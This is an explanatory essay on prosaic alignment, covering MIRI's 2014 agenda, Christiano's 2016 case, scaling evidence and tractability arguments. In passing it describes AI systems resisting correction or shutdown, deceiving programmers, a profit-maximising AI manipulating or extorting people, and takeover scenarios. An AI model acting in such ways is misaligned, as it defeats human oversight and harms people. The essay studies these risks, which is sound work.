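# Prosaic alignment: the case for aiming AI safety research at existing machine-learning methods

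## Alignment research before 2016 and the turn to machine learning

Prosaic alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people want, assuming that people will build those systems by extending existing machine-learning methods. Paul Christiano, who was then working at OpenAI, named the idea in a November 2016 essay. He had long collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that took an older approach. MIRI had spent the preceding years looking for a mathematical theory of reasoning and goals that would hold for almost any advanced AI, whatever methods its makers used.

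Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Alignment is the problem of getting such a machine to pursue the right goals. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Later usage is looser and covers weaker systems that do what their operators intend. Soares and Fallenstein worry that, because more resources help with almost any goal, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to keep its operators from changing it or switching it off.

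### How machine learning works, briefly

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), the network multiplies and adds them through many layers, and numbers come out, such as a score for "cat". The result depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers it multiplies by, of which a large network has millions or billions. Nobody sets these by hand. The programmers choose a loss, a single number L that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and a procedure called gradient descent then reduces it. At each step the computer works out how much L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers L:

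new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of L

After enough steps the network may do its task very well. Its programmers know how they trained it and how well it scores, but they often can't say why it gives the answers it does. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers in this way.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from labelled examples. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward. The reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and search processes can exploit the difference between the two in ways nobody planned for. Soares and Fallenstein recall a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a different kind of search, which mutates designs and keeps the best) to evolve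 an electronic oscillator. The algorithm's solution used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

Scaling up a method means keeping its basic design but using a bigger network, more training data and more computation. Whether scaling alone could take machine learning to AGI was an open question in 2016, and MIRI had taken care that its first research programme did not depend on the answer.

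### The agent-foundations agenda of 2014

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, wrote that programme with his colleague Benya Fallenstein. They picked six problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to raise, whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. Four of the six concern what an agent needs to reason and act reliably, regardless of whether its goals are good.

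The problem of realistic world-models is how a system can learn about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction places the predictor outside the world, which it observes through a single channel, favouring simple hypotheses. A real machine runs on hardware inside the environment it is modelling, so Solomonoff's answers don't carry over. Goals pose a further difficulty. If the goal is to produce diamond, defined by an arrangement of atoms, and the system's best model of the world is written in quantum physics, there must be a way to identify the atoms in that model.

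The decision-theory problem is how to determine which available action is best when the agent is a deterministic program that will in fact take only one of them. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In their example, a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so it recommends defection. But the copies can't choose differently, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. Nobody had a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such logical links, especially when the other player is only a near-copy.

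Research on logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to conclusions when a reasoner has enough information to work them out but not enough time. For example, someone looking at the full plans of a Rube Goldberg machine may not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, but ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

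The last of the four, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how a system can have justified confidence in a successor smarter than itself. The system can't check the successor by working out its every move in advance, because then the successor would be no smarter. Nor can it easily argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a successor that reasons the same way must therefore be sound too. In formal logic, this kind of argument leads to inconsistency because of Gödel's theorems.

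The other two problems, error tolerance and value specification, are closer to what most people would expect from an AI safety agenda. Error tolerance is the problem of building a system that accepts correction, given that a system with mistaken goals would by default have an incentive to resist it. A toy version is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification is the problem of getting a system to learn what people value when nobody can write it all down. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may also label animatronic puppets that mimic happiness as good. Soares and Fallenstein would therefore like a system to notice when its examples leave a question open, and to ask about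 it.

They chose these topics by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could make concrete progress before anyone had a working design for the target system. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification because that field, though they considered it crucial, already had an active research community. It had to be focused, so that solving it would help with aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. And it had to be work that people could not safely delegate to earlier AI systems on the way to the target. They argue that a capable automated engineer could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but that people cannot safely delegate any problem to a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers, so they need to work on error tolerance before relying on AI systems for help.

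The focus criterion fits the list awkwardly. Soares and Fallenstein grant that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory, and that progress there might make capable systems easier to build. They reply that the gain for aligned systems would be much larger, but they had no way to test this. None of the four criteria requires a problem to resemble anything that arises in the systems engineers were training at the time.

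### An argument that predates the agenda

That omission was deliberate, and people had already challenged the thinking behind it. MIRI (2014) published the transcript of a conversation in which Holden Karnofsky, who later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and senior researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its director before Soares. Karnofsky came with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who would be at OpenAI by late 2016.

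Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he did not conclude that MIRI should study such kluges. He pointed out that engineers who write autopilot software use a quite different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted something that worked, and he expected safe AGI to need a different architecture from the ground up too. Yudkowsky was willing to use individual parts, such as a well-understood statistical vision system, in a safe design, but he doubted that anyone could start with a finished kluge and add a safe architecture on top.

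Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development builders can add its results. If builders work safely from the start, less technical research is needed, but someone has to persuade them to do it. Amodei questioned whether a perceptual module whose internals nobody understood would make the whole system dangerous. He and Steinhardt also suspected that a system whose model of the world was crude enough to go badly wrong would mostly fail to work at all. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't afraid of systems with bad models of the world, because false beliefs lead to failures in a way that wrong goals do not. He feared systems whose programmers had misunderstood what they were aiming at.

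The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone could make an AGI built with machine learning safe, rather than about whether machine learning would lead to AGI. MIRI's own director thought it was the likely short cut. The disagreement about safety mattered more as AGI built this way began to look closer.

### What changed by early 2016

In January 2016 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to nil. The search methods that work for chess fail at Go because there are too many possible continuations. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that proposed moves and judged positions. MIRI called the result a major break from the trend in computer Go (*MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter*, 2016, Future of Life Institute copy). Yudkowsky took it as a warning that little time might remain. He worried less about the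 program itself than about its implication that current algorithms were capturing something basic about how human intelligence works.

It is unclear how much of AlphaGo's gain over earlier Go programs would remain on equal hardware. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the single-machine version that looked far ahead of earlier programs used 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and with one graphics chip it would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals, if at all. This weakens the case for an algorithmic leap but does little to ease worries about scaling. MIRI's staff later made a similar point in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), denying that AlphaGo was a large conceptual advance and stressing how few obstacles existing techniques had met when scaled to professional Go. By then they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than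 they had a year or two earlier, but still gave medium-to-high probability to its taking longer.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put at least a 10% probability on "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a lower bar than AGI, because a system could meet it without matching people at everything. He thought expert surveys were too casual to rely on, and drew instead on long technical discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. He warned that these advisers were friends, fairly junior and not a representative sample. His estimate is better evidence of what one important funder had come to believe than of when transformative AI would arrive.

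Karnofsky noted that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion to it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) estimated that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations working on long-term risks from AI, each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

### Half of MIRI turns to machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, led by Jessica Taylor. She would work on it with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch for at least a year. The three made up half of MIRI's research team, and the remaining effort stayed on the 2014 agenda. Taylor wrote in the announcement that the older agenda was neutral on whether AGI would resemble present-day machine learning. Recent progress, however, suggested that fairly simple neural-network methods could be very powerful and general. The new programme therefore addressed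 what to do if techniques similar in character to current ones produced AGI, starting with eight technical problems. Taylor credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with seeding many of the ideas, and thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussions.

Theory of this kind also made collaboration easier, because it had more obvious links to mainstream research than MIRI's papers on logic. It shifted effort towards the parts of the 2014 agenda that were lagging. In a strategy update for MIRI that August, Soares wrote that the previous year had brought sizable progress on logical uncertainty and on the problem of learning from inside the world, but only limited progress on error tolerance (MIRI 2016). The machine-learning programme concentrated on error tolerance and value specification, and he predicted modest progress on both for 2016. MIRI later rated its own progress as limited again on error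 tolerance and slightly greater on value specification.

MIRI still hoped to avoid the scenario that Taylor's team was preparing for, so the announcement was not a change of mind. At a public question session that MIRI (2016) held in October, Taylor said her programme was based on the question of what research one would do now if the technology for AGI were to arrive in about 20 years and be qualitatively similar to deep learning. During that autumn's fundraiser, MIRI staff described this as a relatively pessimistic scenario, with little time for research and systems no more principled than those of 2016. Soares wrote in the fundraiser that he thought good outcomes were unlikely unless researchers had a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reasoned.

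Christiano was more hopeful than Soares about aligning a system without a correct, principled account of how it does its abstract reasoning. Soares told the October session that they both saw this disagreement as a central reason for choosing different projects. Researchers who agreed about the danger, and had helped write each other's problem lists, still had to decide whether to put their very limited effort into existing methods, which might prove impossible to make safe, or into a theory that did not yet exist and might not arrive in time.

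## What "prosaic" AGI and prosaic alignment mean

Christiano published his case for working on existing methods on 19 November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would also encounter no "unknown unknowns", meaning considerations that nobody had thought of in advance. "Prosaic" describes the ideas behind the system, not its abilities, and Christiano was worried about superhuman systems.

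He expected the builders to use reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to reach superhuman performance. In his view, programmers in 2016 could already write code that might produce AGI with enough computing power and adjustment. They would still have to work out many things that he counted as details, such as the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the optimisation strategy, and auxiliary objectives (extra targets that help a network learn). He thought that having the finished system to study might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't show them how to proceed if they had no idea before.

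The definition therefore depends on a judgement about alignment as well as one about intelligence. A technique might count as qualitatively new because it reveals something basic about how intelligence works, or because it changes the alignment problem so much that researchers who had never heard of it would have been working on the wrong thing. Christiano wrote as though these two tests would give the same answer. They often do, but they give different answers for some systems built since 2016.

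To show why such a system would be hard to align, Christiano gives the example of an organisation run by a reinforcement-learning system that maximises profit. Profit is a convenient reward because it is easy to calculate. A very capable system might increase profit by selling cheaper goods, but also by influencing government policy and extorting or manipulating others. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to make such a system act on its shareholders' wishes instead.

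Prosaic alignment assumes the AI is built from known ideas, but the solution can use new ones. Christiano thought alignment did need new ideas. None of the approaches he knew of was ready to be coded, and researchers would need further insights before they knew which experiments to run. A purely theoretical proposal can therefore count as prosaic alignment if it is meant for AI built from known ideas. He thought prosaic alignment should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he claimed only that prosaic AGI had a better than 10% chance of happening.

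### What MIRI's machine-learning programme assumed

Taylor's programme at MIRI looks at first like an example of prosaic alignment, since it prepared for AGI that resembled deep learning. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone described it as MIRI's way of covering the chance of prosaic AGI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, disagreed. He didn't think that any of MIRI's major programmes had focused on prosaic alignment, and he separated three claims that the description had run together:

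- Aligning prosaic AGI is feasible.
- AGI may come from techniques descended from current machine learning.
- Working with machine-learning concepts and systems can improve our understanding of alignment.

Bensinger thought Taylor's programme relied on machine learning being a likely source of AGI, useful to study, or both. As he understood it, the programme assumed that people would need deep new insights into intelligence before they could align an AGI, and it did not rely on prosaic AGI being alignable.

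This position is consistent. Suppose a researcher expects companies to reach AGI by training ever larger neural networks, and studies networks herself because they give her concrete examples of systems that learn the wrong goal. She concludes from those examples that nobody can make such a system safe without a theory of how it reasons, and that the companies should build something else. Neither her forecast about what engineers will do nor her judgement about what is instructive to study commits her to thinking that a solution exists. Muehlhauser took a similar position on machine-learning kluges in 2014.

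Aiming at very capable systems does not distinguish the two programmes either. Taylor et al. (2016) required solutions to work for machine-learning systems much more capable than any that existed. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system failing to discover a discoverable fact or being unable to think of a particular strategy. Christiano could have accepted both conditions. The disagreement was about whether meeting them would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

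Bensinger's distinction is useful, but his first claim is stronger than Christiano needed. Christiano said that nobody had good grounds for confidence that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it was certainly feasible. He also said that strong evidence of infeasibility would itself be very valuable. A person could therefore take up prosaic alignment while thinking it more likely than not to fail, as long as she did not treat its infeasibility as settled.

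### Scaling, messiness and known algorithms

The scaling hypothesis is the view that existing designs will reach AGI if people make them large enough and train them with enough data and computation. If it is true, AGI can be prosaic, but prosaic AGI could also arrive if it is false. Engineers might find that making one design bigger stops helping, and then reach AGI by combining it with other known techniques and fixing many small problems. Christiano's list of unsettled details leaves room for this. The scaling hypothesis is also a prediction, whereas prosaic AGI is a case that researchers might study even if they think it fairly unlikely.

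A search such as gradient descent produces a messy AI, while a principled AI follows from an explicit theory of reasoning. Most of the powerful methods known in 2016 were messy, so a prosaic AGI would very probably be messy too. But a messy AGI need not be prosaic, because how well people understand a system is a separate matter from how much they had to discover to build it. For example, someone might discover a new learning rule by studying the brain, run it on a large computer, and get an AGI that was just as opaque as a neural network but depended on a qualitatively new idea.

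Yudkowsky's closest concept to prosaic AGI is the known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carries much of his thinking, has an entry titled *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*. It defines the term as covering scenarios in which the first decisively powerful AI consists of known algorithms that humans understand and does not modify itself extensively. The AI's advantage might come from a very large computing cluster. The entry's example is a system that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running algorithms similar to deep learning, while its builders continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

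Such a system would make several of MIRI's problems much simpler, including reflective stability, or whether an AI keeps the same goals and safeguards when it can change itself. But nobody knew whether a project that gave up self-improvement could reach a decisive level of capability first, which is one reason MIRI did not restrict itself to such designs. A project might also fail to prevent self-improvement even if it tried. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains don't. An AI that would prefer to think differently might likewise build tools outside itself, and its supervisors might miss some of them.

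KANSI differs from prosaic AGI in two ways. First, a prosaic AGI may redesign itself or build successors, and Christiano's definition doesn't require anyone to understand or monitor what it has learned. Second, "known" in Yudkowsky's term means known to the builders when they build it. If researchers made a fundamental discovery about intelligence in 2030, understood it thoroughly, and used it in a carefully restrained AGI in 2035, that AGI could be KANSI but wouldn't be prosaic by the standards of 2016.

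Deep learning also only partly meets the "known algorithm" condition, because engineers know the training procedure but often don't know what the trained network is doing. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one defender of the concept imagined that the AI's representations would be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts, but large neural networks aren't that transparent by default.

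### Would these systems count?

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most later language models. A transformer processes a text by repeatedly updating its representation of each word using information from the other words. A mechanism called attention calculates how much weight each of those words should get, based on their content. This made it practical to train very large models on text. Was the transformer a qualitatively new idea?

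By Christiano's account, the transformer was not a new idea, because he listed architecture among the details that builders of prosaic AGI would have to work out. A transformer is still a many-layered network trained by gradient descent, and the basic concepts behind such networks were in place by the 1980s. Someone could object that hardly anything would count as new by this standard, and Christiano himself thought that large-scale architecture was the detail most likely to be critical. Whether existing alignment methods still apply is a firmer test. Researchers have used the same basic recipe to train both game-playing networks and transformers on human judgements. The case for calling the transformer a new idea in Christiano's sense would be much stronger if the change of architecture had made that recipe useless.

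The way people trained transformers departed further from Christiano's sketch. A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes later, if at all. Researchers still called the result prosaic. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (July 2023) describes near-term AGI as an extremely large deep-learning model trained on huge amounts of text and other data, and then by reinforcement learning on a very wide set of tasks. On this reading, the success of text prediction was an unexpected result from a known kind of method. A critic could fairly say that Christiano had expected that extending any method other than reinforcement learning to superhuman performance would take new ideas, and that prediction looked so ordinary only in hindsight.

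Reasoning models are a harder case. Developers train a language model further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, and training favours the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers. These methods are all familiar and involve no new idea about intelligence, but they may still change the alignment problem. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that language models behave competently largely because they imitate human text, and that this is also why developers can so easily get them to be helpful and honest. The essay predicts that future AI will depend on reinforcement learning instead, and that such systems will treat people as a resource to manipulate.

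Another reassurance in the 2023 essay was that the prediction stage did not appear to create inner optimisers (trained models that search for ways to reach goals of their own). That observation covers less of a system if more of the system's ability comes from reinforcement learning. So the balance between prediction and reinforcement learning might matter a great deal for safety, even though neither is new. It would still be odd to call reasoning models non-prosaic for this reason, because Christiano's original worry was about powerful reinforcement learning, and reasoning models have brought practice closer to the system he described.

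Some people treat "prosaic" as a matter of degree. *My AGI threat model* assumes a system that keeps updating its model of the world while it is in use, whereas language model developers mostly stop changing the weights after training. A commenter thought that continual updating was an implausible forecast but "isn't terribly non-prosaic". Speaking in degrees seems sensible here. Learning during use is an old idea, but it could invalidate safety tests that developers ran before release, so the two tests for "prosaic" again give different answers, which a yes or no would hide.

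The hardest case to classify is a design that automated AI researchers find. Whether it is prosaic depends more on the design than on who found it. If AI researchers discover a better arrangement of attention layers, their design is as prosaic as a human's would be. If they discover a principle of learning that no person had thought of, the resulting AGI is not prosaic, because it contains the kind of unknown unknown that Christiano's definition excludes. The AI researchers could still be prosaic systems, and aligning them would still be prosaic alignment, but it is unclear how much that would help with aligning the system they design.

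In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one commenter saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. The commenter argued that people already use powerful computational tools to build AI, and that those tools will improve until human involvement no longer helps. The commenter added that if people can align one year's systems, letting those systems help design the next year's does not make alignment significantly harder. The defender of the KANSI concept replied that AI algorithms which create other AI algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment. He pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that achieved some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat.

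The commenter thought "not at all" was far too strong, but granted that there could be a gap. An automated researcher can check whether a design is more capable by running it, but it may have to ask a human whether the design is aligned. Many rounds of redesign also give a mistake more chances to carry forward, especially when the alignment method depends on details of the current system. So it matters in practice whether a method is general enough to keep working after changes its inventors didn't foresee.

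Human participation might make those changes easier to follow. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build systems that do research with people, from first ideas to experiments, rather than making self-improving AI the goal. People would then be present when a new principle emerged and could start asking what it meant for alignment. But the principle would still be new, and people might not understand it even if they had worked with the system that found it.

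### How the phrase loosened

Christiano's early descriptions focused on what the AI would be like. His roundup *My recent posts* lists the essay as "Prosaic AI control" ("control" was his word at the time for roughly what people now call alignment). The summary there doesn't mention experiments, and describes the essay as an argument that research should first consider AI without unknown unknowns.

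As language models improved, people increasingly used "prosaic alignment" for the research those models made possible. In late 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* called it the most popular paradigm in the field, while reporting on an attempt to train a language model never to write violent scenes. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* keeps Christiano's phrases about new ideas and unknown unknowns, but restates them as the assumption that current techniques would produce AGI "if scaled far enough". It adds that the research is often concrete and empirical, because people can try proposals on existing systems. Its examples include learning from human preferences and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge.

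*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* puts the word in quotation marks and applies it to a family of training techniques that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Real AGI* defines AGI by a set of cognitive abilities, including several kinds of continuous learning, and says that most treatments of aligning superintelligence share something like this picture but that prosaic alignment work does not. That may be a fair description of many experiments on current models, but it would be an odd description of Christiano's essay, which was about superhuman systems from the start.

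In a review for the forum LessWrong's retrospective on 2022, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy called researchers whose views are closer to Christiano's "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, and those closer to Yudkowsky's "Poets". Prosers tend to be more optimistic, expect more gradual progress, and prefer to reproduce problems in the laboratory and improve their designs by trial and error. Poets tend to be more pessimistic, think sudden jumps are more likely, and want to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counted most people in industry safety groups as Prosers and herself as a Poet, but said few people were purists.

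Her labels describe real clusters of opinion, but they combine a forecast, a temperament and a preferred way of working, none of which Christiano's definition requires. A researcher could expect known methods to produce sudden jumps in ability, do only theoretical work, and still be working on prosaic alignment.

Several later disputes depend on which meaning people have in mind. When "prosaic alignment" means work on ordinary, limited systems, it makes sense to say that it is the only kind of alignment there will ever be if superintelligence never arrives. This doesn't follow from Christiano's definition, because an AGI with only human-level ability might still depend on a fundamental discovery.

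The same ambiguity affects arguments about whether prosaic alignment can succeed. The central worry in *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* is that training on examples of good behaviour selects for good outputs without controlling the mechanism that produces them, so a clever enough system could give the right answers for the wrong reasons. If that is correct, RLHF alone will not align an AGI, and prosaic alignment in the newer sense is unlikely to succeed. The same is true of Christiano's version only if no possible way of training and checking a neural network would solve the problem, because he never assumed that the techniques available in 2016 were enough.

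When developers train a language model to be polite and follow instructions, they have succeeded at prosaic alignment as many people now use the phrase. This success is easy to mistake for proof that developers can align a prosaic AGI, but it would show that only if the same methods keep working for much more capable systems.

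## The argument for studying prosaic AGI first

Christiano was answering people who wanted to postpone alignment research. Some expected to deal with the problem when it arose, and others thought nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know what it would look like, and if they still can't do anything useful, they have a problem. His case depends on six disputable claims.

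### 1. AGI has a reasonable chance of being prosaic

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have given the same group of designs a 10–20% chance. If so, his estimate did not depend on the excitement about deep learning in 2016. But he was guessing what someone would have said, and he did so after neural networks had started to outperform other methods.

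Critics think that scaled-up deep learning lacks some essential ingredient. An essay in ACM Queue, written when ChatGPT was new, claims that language models are not innately scientific and probably never will be without "new algorithmic paradigms". The forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* would leave prosaic AGI very little chance of arriving soon. A commenter on it objected that the forecast put the chance of parallel learning below 10%, although having many copies of a system gather experience at once was already the dominant practice. The commenter agreed that AI learns much more slowly than people, but expected it to transform the world well before it caught up.

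By late 2026 the critics had a harder case to make. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold rise. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

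Progress on unfamiliar problems has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

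Work without a clear score is still harder for these systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Current systems also remain poor at learning over long periods, which people do routinely. Either weakness might need a new idea, or might shrink with more training as earlier weaknesses did.

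The best-known dissenters are less opposed to Christiano's premise than they may seem. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). But the systems he prefers, which learn to predict how the world will change, are also deep networks, so AGI could still be prosaic even if he is right about language models.

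Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Even if he is right, a later system of the same kind could still be AGI. Marcus recalled in Communications of the ACM that his 2019 book with Ernest Davis was about how current approaches were not leading to AI that people could trust. Someone who agrees, but expects those approaches to produce very capable systems, has a reason to work on prosaic alignment.

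Forecasts of late AGI are a better reason for doubt. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave a median expert date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century and using a demanding definition. The longer AGI takes, the more time people have to discover a new principle that AGI turns out to need. Companies also keep many of their training methods secret, so outsiders can't be certain that recent gains came only from known ideas. Even so, Christiano's argument needed only a 10% chance of prosaic AGI, and a lower figure is now very hard to defend. Prosaic AGI seems more likely than not, as long as a design that automated researchers might discover doesn't count as prosaic by default.

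### 2. Nobody would know how to align it, and building it would not teach them

Christiano's example of a profit-maximising autonomous organisation shows how the danger depends on ability. At first its shareholders control the hardware it runs on and the signal that rewards it, so they can keep the value it creates. While such organisations are weak enough for existing laws and institutions to govern, he thinks they will probably benefit humanity, even if they reinvest all their profits. They become dangerous when they are much more powerful than their owners and the police. The goal of making profit is safe only while people can enforce limits on how the organisations pursue it, so they can become dangerous even if nobody gives them a hostile goal.

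People might not be able to take work back from AI systems. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared relying on them to having ten bad employees for every living person. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, there may be nobody else to give the work to, and giving up AI would take a difficult agreement among competitors. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly until the systems are strong enough to prevent a change. He thought the most likely failure was a gradual drift in which humans understand less and less of what is going on, like a rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything.

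The second half of the premise is that engineers would build such a system without learning how to align it. No alignment proposal was ready to be coded, and Christiano could not name any missing fact that would quickly change that. By finishing an AGI, its builders would learn which architecture worked and get experimental data, but he did not think a lack of that kind of information was holding back the existing proposals.

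*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* later made a similar argument about a more specific training method, in which developers train one powerful neural network on a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software and forecasting, and use human feedback to improve it. The essay treats this as the most straightforward way to reach transformative AI with very little innovation in techniques, and argues that it would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions.

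The best objection is that nobody will go from today's systems to superhuman ones in a single step. *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* argues that capabilities will probably grow fairly smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models, add whatever is missing from the training data or the written specification of how the model should behave, and move on to the next generation without too dangerous a leap. The essay doesn't claim this will definitely work, and grants that AI systems improving themselves, especially without human involvement, could make this argument fail.

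Christiano had partly accepted this point by 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records him saying that evidence will "roll in" as systems become more powerful. For example, developers will see whether a model behaves well only so that it can betray them later, and how it behaves in situations its training did not cover. Such observations show how serious the problem is. That differs from showing how to solve it, but the two are closely linked in practice because a developer who can reproduce a failure can also test repairs. The claim that "building it would not teach us" therefore looks too strong if AI improves gradually, though how far the lessons carry over to much stronger systems remains uncertain.

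A commenter on the essay raised a separate doubt about the profit example. The commenter argued that reward changes how a system thinks without necessarily making it seek reward, so wisely chosen rewards might produce a mind that does carry out human wishes. Christiano agreed that training finds a system that gets a lot of reward, but not necessarily one that tries to get it. He still saw a huge gap between saying that reward has unpredictable effects and knowing how to use it to carry out people's wishes, and he didn't think anyone knew which rewards would do that. Christiano seems right, and if anything the commenter's view makes the designer's job harder, because even a perfect measure of what people want might produce a system that cares about something else.

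Alignment may not be a serious problem. Christiano told AI Impacts that he put the odds of a non-trivial alignment problem at something like two to one, and warned that he would give different numbers if asked again. He had argued in his 2016 essay that if alignment is very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly, or at least produce a candidate solution, and then work on something else.

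### 3. The work is nearly as tractable now as it would be later

Anyone who starts early risks preparing for the wrong machine. Christiano's reply was a small calculation. Suppose that some unknown detail of the future AGI has several possible values and that each needs a completely different approach to alignment, so that work on one is worthless if another turns out to be true. A researcher who puts her next hour into the likeliest case has an expected useful hour equal to the probability of that case. If she knew the answer in advance, the whole hour would be useful. So:

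maximum speed-up from knowing = 1 ÷ (probability of the likeliest case)

Take three possible architectures with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If researchers concentrate on the likeliest, the expected useful share of their work is 0.5, and knowing the answer would make them twice as efficient. If they instead divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, the expected useful share is:

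(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.38

Knowing the answer would then make them about 2.6 times as efficient. This doesn't violate the bound, which applies only to researchers who make the best bet available.

A commenter thought the formula should use the least likely case. If a field puts a fifth of its effort into an architecture with probability 0.2, and that architecture turns out to be the right one, then knowing in advance would have allowed five times as much useful work. Christiano answered that he meant the first marginal unit of effort, which would go to the most likely possibility and have its expected impact multiplied by that possibility's probability. He granted that an unlucky researcher might achieve radically less than if she had known what to work on. The commenter accepted this for one person, but thought that a group would still cover each of the more likely cases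 to reduce its risk.

Christiano's formula is correct for the average loss, but the commenter was asking about the loss when things go badly. In the example, dividing the work lowers the expected useful share by 0.12 but guarantees that at least a fifth of the work is useful, while concentrating it on one case risks wasting all of it. A large group also has reason to divide its work even if it cares only about the average, because its early work on each case is likely to be the most productive. Once work on the 0.5 case is less than 60% as productive as it was at the start, an hour on the untouched 0.3 case is worth more.

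The bound is only reassuring if one case is fairly likely. With ten equally likely architectures, it would allow a tenfold speed-up. Christiano thought that large-scale architectural decisions were the details most likely to matter, and that there were relatively few of them to consider. Researchers also have to be able to list the cases, because they can't divide their effort among ideas nobody has had yet, and this is why the argument suits prosaic AGI.

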